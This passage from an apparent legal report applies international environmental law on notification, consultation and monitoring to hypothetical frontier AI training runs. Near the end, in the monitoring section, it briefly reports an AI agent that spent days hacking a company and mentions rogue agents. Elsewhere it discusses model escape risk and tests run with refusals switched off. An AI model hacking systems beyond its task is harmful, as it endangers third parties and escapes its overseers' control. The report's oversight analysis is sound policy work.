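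Russia went through this procedure for its plan to drill into Lake Vostok, which lies under nearly four kilometres of ice. Other parties worried that the drilling fluid would contaminate the lake, and Russia revised the project. The other states had no veto, but they had the draft years before Russia reached the water in 2012.

The newer example is the agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the High Seas Treaty, which entered into force on 17 January 2026. The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment's *Promising UN High Seas Treaty enters into force* (2026) counted 83 ratifications at that point. According to IUCN's *From Entry into Force to Early Implementation* (2026), parties must now assess the potential impacts of all planned activities before authorising them. Under the agreement, a party first screens any activity that may have more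 than a minor or transitory effect, or whose effects are poorly understood. It must then carry out a full assessment if there are reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution or significant harm.

A party that screens an activity and decides it needs no full assessment must publish that decision. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views with that party and with the agreement's scientific body. A similar rule would be valuable for AI training runs, because without it a government that wrongly decided a run needed no full assessment would never have to tell anyone.

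Article 32 of the agreement comes closest to what State A needs. It requires public notification through a shared website and the agreement's secretariat, with opportunities for all states to take part. Among these states, it singles out the "potentially most affected States", which include coastal states whose rights over natural resources the activity may affect and states whose own activities in the area it may disturb.

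Both regimes are treaties about places that belong to nobody, and their parties agreed in advance to be notified. Nothing similar binds governments on AI. Antarctic evaluations are also rare, usually a few a year at most, so parties have time to read them carefully. The procedures are still useful models because they show that governments will accept wide circulation of assessments when they can't identify in advance who would be harmed.

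### The parallel with solar geoengineering

Lawyers are having a similar debate about solar geoengineering, which means cooling the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space. Almost every state would be potentially affected. The most discussed method would use aircraft to spray tiny particles into the upper atmosphere, and one country could deploy it alone. *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?* (Sulyok, 2025) lists possible side effects that include disrupted monsoons and damage to the ozone layer. Suddenly stopping after many years would make temperatures rise rapidly.

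Sulyok argues that the customary duty of prevention already limits such projects before any harm occurs, although no court has yet found a breach of that duty without material harm. Two months after her article appeared, the International Court of Justice accepted that the duty covers global environmental processes, which strengthens her argument. She thinks that people discussing AI already acknowledge the limits of existing law more clearly than people discussing geoengineering do. This seems generous to the AI debate, because the customary environmental law that the Court has recognised clearly covers particles in the atmosphere, but lawyers still disagree over whether it covers the misuse of a model at all.

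One of her examples is a cold country that expects to benefit from warming and might claim that successful cooling harms it. An AI equivalent would be a country whose call centres lose their customers to the new model. Its loss would be real, but it would come from ordinary competition with a model that was working as intended, and the no-harm rule has never covered ordinary competition. State A should leave such losses out, because otherwise nearly every country would count as potentially affected, whether or not the training run put it in danger.

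Research on geoengineering suggests that the list of potentially affected states should grow with the scale of the project. Sulyok notes that it is an open question whether research calls for the same level of care as deployment. An outdoor test that releases a few kilograms of particles would not change any country's monsoon, but a fleet of aircraft spraying for decades could. Similarly, State A would have no reason to notify other states about the company's small test models, but it would have good reason to notify many governments before pre-training begins.

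These proposals also show how hard it is to agree on a common procedure. At the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024, Switzerland proposed more work on geoengineering research, then withdrew the proposal after African countries objected. Both supporters and opponents of geoengineering can see a notification system as a step towards accepting it, and some governments may see notices of training runs the same way.

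### Whether a duty owed to everyone is owed to no one

Critics of wide notification can object on legal as well as practical grounds. Legally, they can argue that the duty protects particular states from particular harm, so a danger to the world in general falls outside it. Pemmaraju recounts a related difficulty from 1996, when the special rapporteur, Julio Barbosa, considered extending the International Law Commission's work to harm to areas that belong to no state. Damage to such areas did not fit the topic unless it had measurable physical effects on people, property or resources under some state's control. States had mostly dealt with such damage by banning particular substances or activities.

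AI harm is different because it would occur in a particular state, for example through an attack on a hospital. State A does not know beforehand which state that will be, but this uncertainty is no reason to treat the risk as if no state will be harmed.

Dividing the risk among countries can nevertheless make it look negligible. Suppose the 0.3 per cent chance of an escape is equally likely to fall on each of 193 countries. Each then faces a chance of about one in 64,000, and State A could truthfully tell every government that its own risk is tiny. The best answer is the order of steps in the 2015 judgment, under which State A assesses the whole 0.3 per cent before it looks for affected states. If State A could use the small individual shares to avoid notifying anyone, it would have weaker duties for a danger spread over the whole world than for the same danger to a single neighbour, which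 would be an odd result for a duty to prevent harm.

No court has adopted this reasoning for notification, and State A could fairly object that a country facing a one in 64,000 risk is hardly "potentially affected" in any useful sense. That objection is stronger against a duty to send every government the full assessment than against a duty to send a short notice, which takes almost no effort.

The practical objection is that when everybody receives a notice, nobody feels responsible for reading it. The Sizewell C letter addressed this sensibly by giving each government six weeks to say whether it wanted to take part and treating silence as a no. The United Kingdom then had to deal in detail only with those that replied. With AI, a government will sometimes stay silent because its ministry has no one who understands the subject, and those countries may well have the weakest hospital defences.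 State A should therefore write again, privately, to the countries its assessment identifies as most exposed, rather than treat their silence as a no.

In the example run, State A would send a short notice to all governments before day 0 and a fuller one to State B and the 40 countries with vulnerable facilities. Any other state, including State C, would also receive the fuller notice if it replied with a reasoned concern. Current law clearly requires only part of this. If custom covers misuse of the model, the 40 countries have a strong claim to be notified, and so does State B if it faces a risk of its own. Notifying the remaining states would be mostly a matter of policy, unless the assessment found a danger to every country, such as an engineered pandemic.

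## Notifying other states before a run

State A's assessment has found a risk, and State A knows which governments to notify. It still has to decide when to send the notice, what to include and how long to wait for replies. The International Court of Justice has been fairly clear about when a state must give notice, but State A has to rely mostly on the 2001 Articles, which do not bind it, for the notice's contents and the deadline for replies.

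### No assessment, no ruling on notice

Under paragraph 104 of the International Court of Justice's 2015 judgment, the duty to notify depends on an assessment that "confirms" a risk of significant harm. In the dispute over Route 1856, Nicaragua argued that Costa Rica should have notified it because Costa Rica had every reason to expect such harm. Costa Rica replied that the road did not reach the threshold, that it had invited Nicaragua to consultations anyway, and that Nicaragua had created the emergency that made the road necessary. The Court held in paragraph 168 that the duty to notify "does not call for examination", because Costa Rica had never carried out the assessment.

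This has some logic, since a court cannot ask what an assessment confirmed if nobody carried one out. But the Court had already found, from facts available in 2010, that the road carried a risk of significant harm. It could have held that a state may not rely on its own failure to carry out a required assessment.

The gap matters more for AI than for roads. Nicaragua could see the construction from its own river, so Costa Rica had little to gain from silence. A foreign government may not know that a training run is under way, and a company racing its competitors would want to keep its plans private. A government that wanted to help the company could skip the study and never have to describe the run to anyone, at the risk of being found in breach for skipping the study alone.

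A government that does the study might still use the word "confirms" to avoid giving notice. If the company told officials that refusals by the model and checks on customers make the risk of misuse insignificant, State A could say that its assessment confirms no significant risk. This reading fits badly with the rest of the sentence in paragraph 104, which requires notice where it is needed to work out the right precautions. State A should therefore judge the risk before counting any precaution that another state might reasonably question.

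### Chile, Bolivia and the threshold for notice

The International Court of Justice returned to the threshold in *Status and Use of the Silala* (2022), a judgment on a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. The river's springs lie between 0.5 and 3 km from the border, according to the Court's summary of the case, *Dispute over the Status and Use of the Waters of the Silala* (2022). Neither state had joined the UN's 1997 convention on international watercourses, so customary law governed the dispute.

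Chile complained that Bolivia had not told it about a series of plans, including a 1999 concession to a company that wanted to sell the water, and later a fish farm, a weir, a bottling plant, ten houses and a military post. Chile had asked for information about several of these plans, and Bolivia had refused, at one point because it denied that the Silala was an international watercourse.

Chile relied on Article 11 of the 1997 convention, which requires states to exchange information on the possible effects of planned measures. It argued that this duty was also customary law and covered any effect, harmful or beneficial. The Court disagreed because it found no general practice or acceptance as law. The International Water Law Project's *Preliminary Reflections on the ICJ Decision* (2022) notes that the Court had not clarified this point before.

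Chile also wanted a lower threshold for notice, the "significant adverse effect" in Article 12 of the convention. The Court held that custom was no stricter than its own earlier test, and in paragraph 118 it required notice of "any planned activity that poses a risk of significant harm" to the other state. Chile lost because most of Bolivia's plans had come to nothing, the houses stood empty, and Chile had not alleged that the military post, the only part in use, posed a risk.

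If states that share a river need not notify each other of every project, State A can hardly be required to notify other states of every training run. It could start training the translation model without notifying anyone. Moradi's *Review of the ICJ's Judgment in Chile v. Bolivia* criticises the decision for encouraging states to act unilaterally. The criticism is fair because the government that wants the project also makes the first judgement about its risk, and its neighbours may never see the reasoning.

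However, the judgment may help a state that faces an unassessed run. Bolivia had argued that a state owes notice only if an assessment confirms the risk. Paragraphs 118 and 125 state the duty without that condition, so the affected state could argue that State A owed notice because the risk existed, even if State A had not assessed it. This argument is uncertain because the Court also quoted paragraph 104 with approval and was discussing states that share a river.

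The judgment also suggests that a state does not commit a breach by failing to screen a harmless project. The Court said it would not need to consider whether Bolivia had assessed the risk objectively unless one of the activities posed a risk of significant harm.

### Notice before the decision

In Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay should have sent Argentina the assessments before deciding whether the mills were environmentally acceptable. Early notice would have let Argentina help ensure they were complete. Uruguay had followed its own legislation, but the Court held that a state cannot use national law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty.

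McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, counts 19 months between ENCE's application and the joint river commission's receipt of the whole file, which Argentina had to forward. Uruguay had authorised the mill more than four months before the commission received it. McIntyre thinks the 2010 *Pulp Mills* judgment matters most for establishing a customary duty to notify that binds every state. This overstates the judgment, whose findings on notice rested on the 1975 treaty, but the 2015 and 2022 judgments have since recognised the duty he described.

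The rule on timing is probably also part of custom, because a state that notifies others only after making its decision cannot consult them about precautions. State A cannot rely on a company's blog post or a newspaper report about a new model as notice, even if every foreign ministry has read it. In Pulp Mills, the Court recalled an earlier case in which Djibouti might have learned from the press why France had refused a request. Press reports did not count, because France itself had to give Djibouti the reasons.

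In the South China Sea arbitration (2016), the Philippines challenged China's construction of artificial islands on seven reefs. Chinese officials and scientists said repeatedly that they had studied the effects thoroughly. The tribunal asked for a copy of any assessment, but China, which refused to take part in the case, sent none. The tribunal could not tell whether a proper assessment existed and decided that it did not need to know, because China had breached Article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea by failing to communicate one.

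The result is almost the reverse of paragraph 168, where Costa Rica avoided a ruling on notice because it had no assessment. China lost although it might have had one. The difference comes from the treaty, which requires states to publish their results or give them to international organisations. Custom contains no rule that clear. The award still supports a neighbour's argument that an assessment kept inside a ministry is of little use to the people at risk.

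### Six months and a 120-day run

None of these judgments sets a deadline for replies under customary law. Under Article 8 of the 2001 Articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the state of origin must give the affected state "timely notification of the risk and the assessment", together with the available technical and other relevant information behind the assessment. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity.

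Six months is a maximum, so State A can decide sooner if everyone has replied and need not wait indefinitely for a government that never answers. But the example run's pre-training lasts only four months. The table shows what would happen if State A sent its notice on day 0 and let the company start at once. The response periods come from procedures that governments have already used or agreed to.

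| Procedure | Time to respond | Pre-training finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| British notice on the Sizewell C nuclear station | 6 weeks | 35% |
| British offer to other states on Hinkley Point C | 12 weeks | 70% |
| Draft evaluations for Antarctica | 90 days | 75% |
| 2001 Articles, and the 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay | about 180 days | 100%, with post-training two months old |

To follow Article 8, State A therefore has to send the notice about six months before day 0. If the assessment takes two months, the company must hand over its plans about eight months before the run. That is possible, but the forecasts would be older and less reliable. The assessment relies on tests of the company's previous model, and developers now release models so often that the previous one might still be in post-training when State A has to send the notice.

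Later discoveries are harder to fit into this schedule. Article 6 requires a new authorisation for any major change to an activity, which under Articles 7 and 8 would mean a new assessment and another period for replies. If tests on day 60 show that the checkpoint is much better at hacking than the company forecast, the six-month period would end on about day 240, long after staff were due to begin using the model and the company was due to send it to State B. If the tests show this on day 120, the period would end on about day 300, just in time for release. The six-month rule therefore works for decisions about customers, but it is too slow for decisions during training unless the company stops and waits.

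Developers have some reason to object that six months is far too long in such a fast-moving industry, and because the 2001 Articles are not binding, State A could defend a shorter period as reasonable. However, the governments with the fewest specialists need the most time, and their hospitals may be the easiest to attack. A reasonable compromise would be to notify governments six months ahead, ask each to say within six weeks whether it wants to take part, and give those that do the rest of the period. State A could then allow 30 days for replies to any later update, provided the original notice explained which results would prompt one.

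Article 8 also assumes a permit procedure, which most governments lack for training runs. State A could treat its officials' acceptance of the assessment as the decision it must delay, but it would still need a legal power to make the company delay the run.

### States that receive no notice

A government that State A does not notify can send a reasoned request under Article 11 of the 2001 Articles. Chile lost after asking about projects near the river without saying what harm they might do, so a government worried about the example run should describe the harm it fears, such as an attack on its hospitals, and list the software those hospitals use. It could support the request with the company's public statements, the previous model's High rating for cybersecurity, and evidence of a new 140-megawatt load at the company's site.

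Article 11 would also reduce the advantage of skipping an assessment, because State A would have to give its reasons for refusing within a reasonable time, which it could hardly do without studying the run. However, the Court has not said that this article reflects custom, and its rejection in Silala of a general duty to exchange information weakens the case that it does.

### The headings of a notice

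A notice should give the recipient enough information to judge the danger to itself. The table shows a possible notice to one of the 40 exposed countries, using the invented figures from State A's assessment.

| Heading | What State A sends | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | The responsible ministry, the company, and an official who can answer technical questions | Nothing |
| The run | About 10^27 operations over 120 days in State A, staff use from day 60, post-training in State B, release on about day 300, weights not published | The weights, the model's design, the training data and methods |
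| The risk | A 2% chance of theft before release, a 0.3% chance of an escape causing physical damage, and 0 to 40 extra attacks on hospitals a year | Nothing |
| Effect on the recipient | Its own vulnerable hospitals and water utilities, and the outdated software they run | The same details for other countries |
| Tests and forecasts | Success rates in simulated attacks with refusals switched off, expected changes, and the main gaps in knowledge | Working attacks, unrepaired flaws, and anything that would help someone make a weapon |
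| Safeguards | Isolation from the internet, two-person approval for copying weights, customer checks, and the test result that would stop staff use | Passwords, network layouts, and details that would help someone get past the filters |
| Omissions | A list of the kinds of information withheld, with a reason for each | Nothing |
| Reply | The deadline, and the dates of later updates | Nothing |

The short notice to all other governments would contain the first three headings, without the detailed estimates, and the last heading. The heading on omissions is there because a recipient cannot ask for something it does not know exists. A vague notice would not save State A much trouble, because the International Law Commission's commentary on Article 9 says that a state may request consultations simply to clear up ambiguities in a notice.

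### What a state may keep secret

Article 14 allows the state of origin to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. The state must still cooperate in good faith and provide "as much information as possible under the circumstances". Almost everything about a commercial model concerns someone's intellectual property, so in practice the duty of good faith has to limit what the state withholds.

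The weights are the easiest to withhold, because a recipient does not need a copy of the model to understand the risk, and every copy creates another opportunity for theft. If a government doubts the test results, State A can let that government's experts submit tasks to a checkpoint on the company's servers and watch the outcome. Methods are also fairly easy to withhold, although a government might need a general description if a new design made the model harder to monitor.

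The amount of computation is more contentious. OpenAI declined to publish it for GPT-4, along with the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. But computation is one of the few facts a foreign official can use to compare a future run with earlier ones. State A could give a range, such as 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27 operations, which would be almost as useful to a health ministry as the exact figure but less useful to a competitor. Release dates can be approximate for the same reason.

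Ireland lost a case about this kind of secrecy in 2003. The United Kingdom had removed commercial passages from two reports on the MOX plant, and Ireland sought the full text under a treaty on the north-east Atlantic. The tribunal rejected the claim because most of its members thought the missing passages, largely about production and sales, were not environmental information under the treaty. By analogy, State A could leave out the company's prices and revenue forecasts. The case gives a company much less support for withholding a test result, because the result describes the danger.

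Details of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to handle, because the recipient may need them for its defence and a criminal could use them for an attack. Suppose each government has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a document, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 33 per cent if the document goes to 40 governments and about 85 per cent if it goes to 192. If the company's tests reveal a previously unknown flaw in hospital software, State A should first make sure that the software's maker learns of it and can repair it. In its notice, State A can then tell each exposed country which product to update, without explaining how the attack works.

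Governments will be most reluctant to share information about models they train for their own armed forces or intelligence services. Article 14 does not say whether a state may conceal the existence of such a run. The better reading is that it may not, because Article 14 limits the information a notice contains, and a government that sends no notice is not providing as much information as possible. State A could reply that the existence of the run is vital to its security. A foreign government that knew nothing of the run would also have no reason to send a request under Article 11.

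## Consulting other states, who have no veto

Some governments that receive State A's notice will want changes to the run. State A must discuss those changes with them in good faith but does not need their permission to go ahead. Lawyers usually trace this rule to a 1957 arbitration about a lake in the Pyrenees.

### A French lake and Spanish farms

Water from Lake Lanoux in France runs into the River Carol, which crosses into Spain after about 25 km and irrigates farmland there. In 1950 the state electricity company, Electricité de France, applied to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water towards the River Ariège to generate electricity. The diverted water would end up in the Atlantic instead of the Mediterranean.

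In 1953 France offered to leave Spanish users enough water for their existing needs and to pay compensation. In 1954 it offered to return as much water as it took, through a tunnel from the Ariège that would join the Carol before the border. It later added a guaranteed minimum of 20 million cubic metres a year, access to the works for a Spanish consular official, and a schedule that returned more water during the irrigation season. Spain rejected any diversion. It argued that a border treaty of 1866 and international custom both required its agreement before work began.

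In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), also called *Lac Lanoux*, five arbitrators decided for France. They reasoned that requiring a neighbour's consent to a project would let the neighbour veto, even arbitrarily, what another state does on its own territory. They would accept such a serious limit on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence, and found none in the treaty or in state practice. The first draft of a 1923 convention on hydroelectric power had made prior agreement compulsory, but the final text left each state free to build. Practice did show that states should try to reach agreements and consider each other's proposals in good faith.

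### What good faith required of France

France could not escape this duty by insisting that its project would do no harm, because the arbitrators regarded Spain as the sole judge of its own interests. France had to examine any alternative Spain proposed, not just take note of Spanish complaints. It could still prefer its own scheme if it took reasonable account of Spain's interests, including those that were not legal rights. Even if the talks failed because Spain was stubborn, France had to give those interests a reasonable place in the final design.

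The arbitrators also listed the signs of bad faith: breaking off discussions without justification, abnormal delay, ignoring agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. France passed the test largely because its offers had improved considerably. Eight months after the award, France and Spain concluded the *Agreement between the government of the French Republic and the Spanish government* (1958). In its preamble, they cited the French proposals of December 1955 as well as the award, so the failed talks had still been useful.

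France had also suspended some ancillary works during the talks, and told Spain so in October 1955. The next month it agreed to a new joint commission, but said it would resume its freedom of action if the commission had reached no conclusion within three months. On 6 March 1956 the commission gave up, and work resumed on 3 April.

The arbitrators thought it normal for states to promise a pause of this kind to help negotiations go well, but they held that a state does not have to suspend its powers merely because another state disputes them, unless it has agreed to do so. A promise to wait until the two sides agreed would have given Spain the veto that the arbitrators had refused it.

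### The standstill in Pulp Mills

In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that the 1975 treaty on the River Uruguay barred Uruguay from building while it was negotiating with Argentina (paragraphs 143 to 149). The treaty did not expressly impose this duty not to authorise or begin an activity during notification and consultation, often called a standstill. The Court reasoned that negotiations would have no purpose if the planning state could go ahead before they finished.

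In paragraphs 154 to 157, the Court rejected Argentina's position that the standstill should last until the Court had ruled on the mills. The treaty let the Court settle disputes about what the treaty meant, but did not make it the final authority on whether Uruguay could build a mill. Once the negotiations had failed, on 3 February 2006, Uruguay could therefore proceed "at its own risk", meaning that the Court might later hold it responsible and order a remedy. The Court had already said in a 2006 order that construction at the site could not create a fait accompli.

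State A would be in much the same position if consultations about the example run failed. It could let the company start the run, but it would have to answer for the consequences.

### Whether custom requires a standstill

It is much less clear whether State A must delay the run while consultations continue. Pulp Mills interpreted a treaty between two states. In paragraph 145 the International Court of Justice added that the treaty was "perfectly in keeping with the requirements of international law on the subject", because good faith governs cooperation between states. The Court may have meant that general international law also requires a state to wait during consultations, or, more narrowly, only that states must perform their treaties in good faith, which is the rule it went on to cite.

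Uruguay accepted that a state must not carry out a project during negotiations, which gives the broad reading some support. But this was one government's concession, and the 1957 arbitrators had taken almost the opposite view. Paragraph 104 of the 2015 judgment requires consultation in good faith but does not mention a standstill.

Other texts support a limited pause. The 1997 convention on international watercourses lets a notified state request a six-month pause during consultations. Article 11 of the 2001 Articles covers states that received no notice. If such a state requests it, the state of origin must take feasible precautions during the talks and suspend the activity "where appropriate". That qualifier would make little sense if every consultation automatically required a suspension.

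These authorities are best read as requiring State A, in good faith, to delay for a reasonable time any step that would make the talks pointless. The time limit is consistent with the 1957 award, whose arbitrators worried that a dispute could block a project indefinitely. If State C has asked for tests before staff use the checkpoint, State A should not let staff start while it considers the request. But State A could fairly reply that the Court has imposed a standstill only under a treaty.

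### Article 9 and the balance of interests

Article 9 of the 2001 Articles contains the fuller rule. Any of the states concerned can request consultations, and the others must then take part. They must agree at the start on a reasonable time frame, and look for acceptable measures to prevent significant harm or at least minimise the risk. If they fail to agree, the state of origin may authorise the activity, but it must still take the affected state's interests into account. The International Law Commission explains in its commentary that it wanted to deny the affected state a veto without reducing consultation to a formality.

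The solution should rest on "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists factors to weigh, including the degree of risk, the benefits of the activity, the cost of precautions, who is prepared to pay for them, whether the same benefits could be obtained in another way, and the standards that the affected state applies to its own similar activities. The last factor is particularly useful between rivals, because State C would have a weak case for demanding tests that it does not require of its own developers.

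### What State C could ask

In this invented example, State C, whose companies are racing State A's, replies to the notice and asks for consultations. It explains that many of its hospitals run outdated software and makes the three requests in this table.

| State C's request | A good-faith answer | A sign of a sham |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers examine the checkpoint before staff use it on day 60 | State A proposes testers from a country both governments trust, who work on the company's servers and report success rates to both | State A rejects all outside testing and sends the company's press release |
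| The servers stay isolated from the internet during staff use and post-training, as well as pre-training | State A agrees, or explains which connections staff need and how it will limit them | State A replies only that the model is secure |
| Staff use starts 30 days later, so that testers can finish | State A agrees, or offers 14 days and begins the tests earlier | State A promises to consider the delay and lets staff start before it replies |

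State A can refuse any of these requests if it gives reasons and shows that it has considered State C's interests. Refusing all three would be harder to justify, because outside testing and isolation cost little compared with the run. If State A rejected them without offering anything in return, it would look more like a state that had already made up its mind than like France in 1956.

State C has to behave reasonably too. If it rejects every proposal because it opposes the run itself, State A can end the talks and proceed, as France did. The 1957 arbitrators considered how much each side had been willing to give up when they judged whether the French scheme was fair.

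State A will probably receive similar requests from several of the 40 exposed countries. Article 9 does not require it to negotiate separately with each country about the same testers, so it could invite them to a joint meeting and then hold private talks about each country's weaknesses.

### Why waiting costs more in a race

At an invented price of $2 an hour each, the 100,000 accelerators in the example run would cost $4.8 million a day to rent. A 30-day halt could waste $144 million. The company can avoid most of this loss by using the accelerators for other work, such as serving customers. Delaying staff use of the model would cost even less, since pre-training could continue.

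The company cannot avoid falling behind its competitors so easily. At the threefold yearly improvement in methods assumed earlier, the computation needed to reach the same ability falls to about 58 per cent after six months. A rival that starts then could match the planned run of 10^27 operations with about 5.8 × 10^26. State A's company could use the better methods too, but it would have to redesign its run and might still lose customers in the meantime. Botnia did not face this problem, because no competitor was trying to build the same mill across the river.

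State C could exploit this by asking for one meeting after another while its own companies keep training. An agreed deadline is the simplest protection. State A should start talks as soon as a government replies, so that most consultation happens in the six months between the notice and day 0 and delays the run very little. State A could also offer a longer pause if State C pauses a comparable run. If State C refused, its demand for delay would look more like an attempt to catch up.

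A government also needs the legal power to make a company wait. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes opinion piece republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes an American executive order of June 2026. The order calls for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and it rejects compulsory licensing. A government with only this kind of framework could not confidently promise another state a standstill, because the company could decline to cooperate.

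### Consulting the people at risk

Pulp Mills leaves some doubt about whether State A must also consult the people at risk. The International Court of Justice found no such obligation in the texts Argentina cited, but did not rule out a duty from another source. Argentina and Uruguay both accepted that an impact assessment should include consulting the people likely to be affected.

Uruguay's own consultation was fairly extensive. Residents of both countries attended a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004 and submitted 138 documents with questions or concerns. A non-profit organisation working for the International Finance Corporation later held more than 80 interviews with fishermen, farmers, hotel businesses and others.

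State A therefore has no clear customary duty to consult foreign hospital staff or patients about the example run. It would still be sensible for State A to ask hospital IT staff in a few exposed countries how quickly they could repair a flaw or replace a service the company had withdrawn. State A could arrange this through those countries' governments without publishing anything that would help an attacker. A public hearing like the one in Fray Bentos would be more difficult because State A would have to keep much of the evidence secret, whereas residents of Fray Bentos could discuss a known site and industry.

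### The dialogue between the United States and China

The closest example of rival governments discussing these risks is the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. At earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials came to discuss AI dangers, but the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as "a trap". In November 2024 the two governments still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

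ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements from September. Each describes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in or by November, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

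There has been modest progress since then. In *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), the Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development.

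None of this is yet consultation in the legal sense, which concerns a particular planned activity and takes place early enough to change the plan. The dialogue covers AI risks in general. The channel would be for incidents that had already happened, and experts expect it to stay that way. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report from the American government's broadcaster VOA, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country could trigger a warning. He says both governments would first need to require their own companies to report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

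The exchange on testing comes closest to consultation, because agreed tests would make it much easier for State A and State C to discuss a particular run. But Bessent spoke of tests before release, which in the example run could come as late as day 300. The dialogue is also poor evidence of custom, since neither government said in its announcement that international law requires it. And it leaves out the other states that an American or Chinese model might harm.

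It could still develop into something closer to consultation. The two governments could begin by telling each other, a few weeks ahead, when a very large run will start and which safeguards will apply. They could do this without settling the legal question.

### Whether catastrophic risks justify a veto

The case for a veto starts from a question the 1957 arbitrators did not have to decide, which is whether another state can veto a project that creates an "abnormal risk". They noted that nobody had clearly claimed that the dam did so. If the tunnel had failed, Spain would have lost some water for a time, and France could have restored it or paid for it. A state can reasonably be allowed to proceed at its own risk when a court can repair the harm afterwards. No court could repair the harm from an engineered pandemic that killed millions of people, and most of the people exposed to the risk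 would have lived outside the state that took it.

A calculation supports this case. Suppose a certain kind of run is too dangerous for anyone to start, and five states could each host one. If each state has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the run safe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41 per cent. If all five had to agree, the chance would be one in 100,000. States have also accepted consent rules before. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a state may not export hazardous waste to a country that has not agreed to receive it.

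The veto could be narrow. The opinion piece from Geneva reports that governments increasingly agree on a short list of extreme dangers, including AI help with biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous systems. A veto limited to those dangers would not let a country block a translation model or protect its call centres from competition.

Opponents can also begin with the 1957 award. Spain had argued that the works would give France the physical power to cut off the river, even if France promised never to do so. The arbitrators replied that technology had given people many ways to break their promises, but that the risk of misuse had "so far" not led to a rule requiring the consent of the threatened states. Three countries had nuclear weapons at the time, and none had asked its neighbours for permission. Many states later agreed not to acquire them, but they did so by treaty.

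Requiring every state to agree would also block safe runs. If each of the five states has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe run dangerous, the rule would block about 41 per cent of safe runs. If all of the other 192 members of the United Nations had to agree, and each had a 2 per cent chance of refusing for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute, at least one would refuse about 98 per cent of the time. Some of the blocked models might have found and repaired the software flaws that criminals use to attack hospitals.

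A veto could also make governments more secretive. State A loses little by telling State C about a run that State C cannot stop, but if State C had a veto, State A would have a strong reason to screen the run carelessly or conceal it. The affected states might then lose both the information and the chance to object.

Giving each state a veto would therefore be a bad rule, and current custom does not provide one. The argument from irreversible harm is much stronger for letting a large majority of states stop a run that independent experts have linked to one of the listed dangers. Only a treaty could create that procedure, and the leading AI states would have to join it.

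Other states have no veto, but State A still has its own duty to prevent significant harm to them, so it is not free to approve every run. If its assessment found a one in 100 chance that a run would cause a pandemic, and no precaution that would reduce that chance, due diligence would probably require State A to refuse the run, even if every government it consulted had agreed to it.

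## Monitoring a run and warning of emergencies

State A's duties continue after the company starts pre-training. Officials have to watch for effects that the assessment missed, and they may have to warn other governments within hours if a model escapes.

### Monitoring the run

In paragraph 205 of Pulp Mills, the International Court of Justice required continuous monitoring of a project's environmental effects once operations start and, where necessary, throughout the project's life. Due diligence also requires State A to supervise private operators, so it cannot leave monitoring of the model to the company alone. Officials need to see the test results and check that the alarms work.

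Uruguay's monitoring was fairly thorough. Its environmental agency and consultants for the International Finance Corporation both reported on Botnia's discharges after the mill opened. Measurements from a single day showed nitrogen, nitrates and certain halogen compounds each above their limits, but the mill's permit allowed yearly averages. Yearly averages would be a poor standard for a model's escape, which may do all its damage in one day.

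Argentina complained that Uruguay had much better access to the evidence. The Court disagreed because Argentina had gathered plenty of its own data and had seen Uruguay's. A state worried about a training run would have a stronger complaint, since it cannot collect its own data from a company's servers. State A should therefore send it the main monitoring results. Article 12 of the 2001 Articles supports this, because it requires states to exchange relevant information while an activity continues.

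Monitoring a model that uses computers produces an enormous amount of data. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that OpenAI often runs several tests at once and that its staff sometimes struggle to keep up. OpenAI later searched its old records for incidents it had missed. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, by October 2026 OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50,000 terabytes with about 7,000 chips. That is about a tenth of what the chips in the example run would cost to rent. Live monitoring may be expensive too, but it can find an incident while a warning is still useful.

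### What should reopen the assessment

In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), the International Court of Justice told Hungary and Slovakia to "look afresh" together at the environmental effects of a power plant already running on the Danube. It reasoned that states must take new environmental standards into account both when planning new activities and when continuing old ones. The two states had a treaty on the project, so the passage is not a general rule about reassessment. But an earlier draft of the International Law Commission's articles also treated prevention as including notice of risks that arise or are recognized later.

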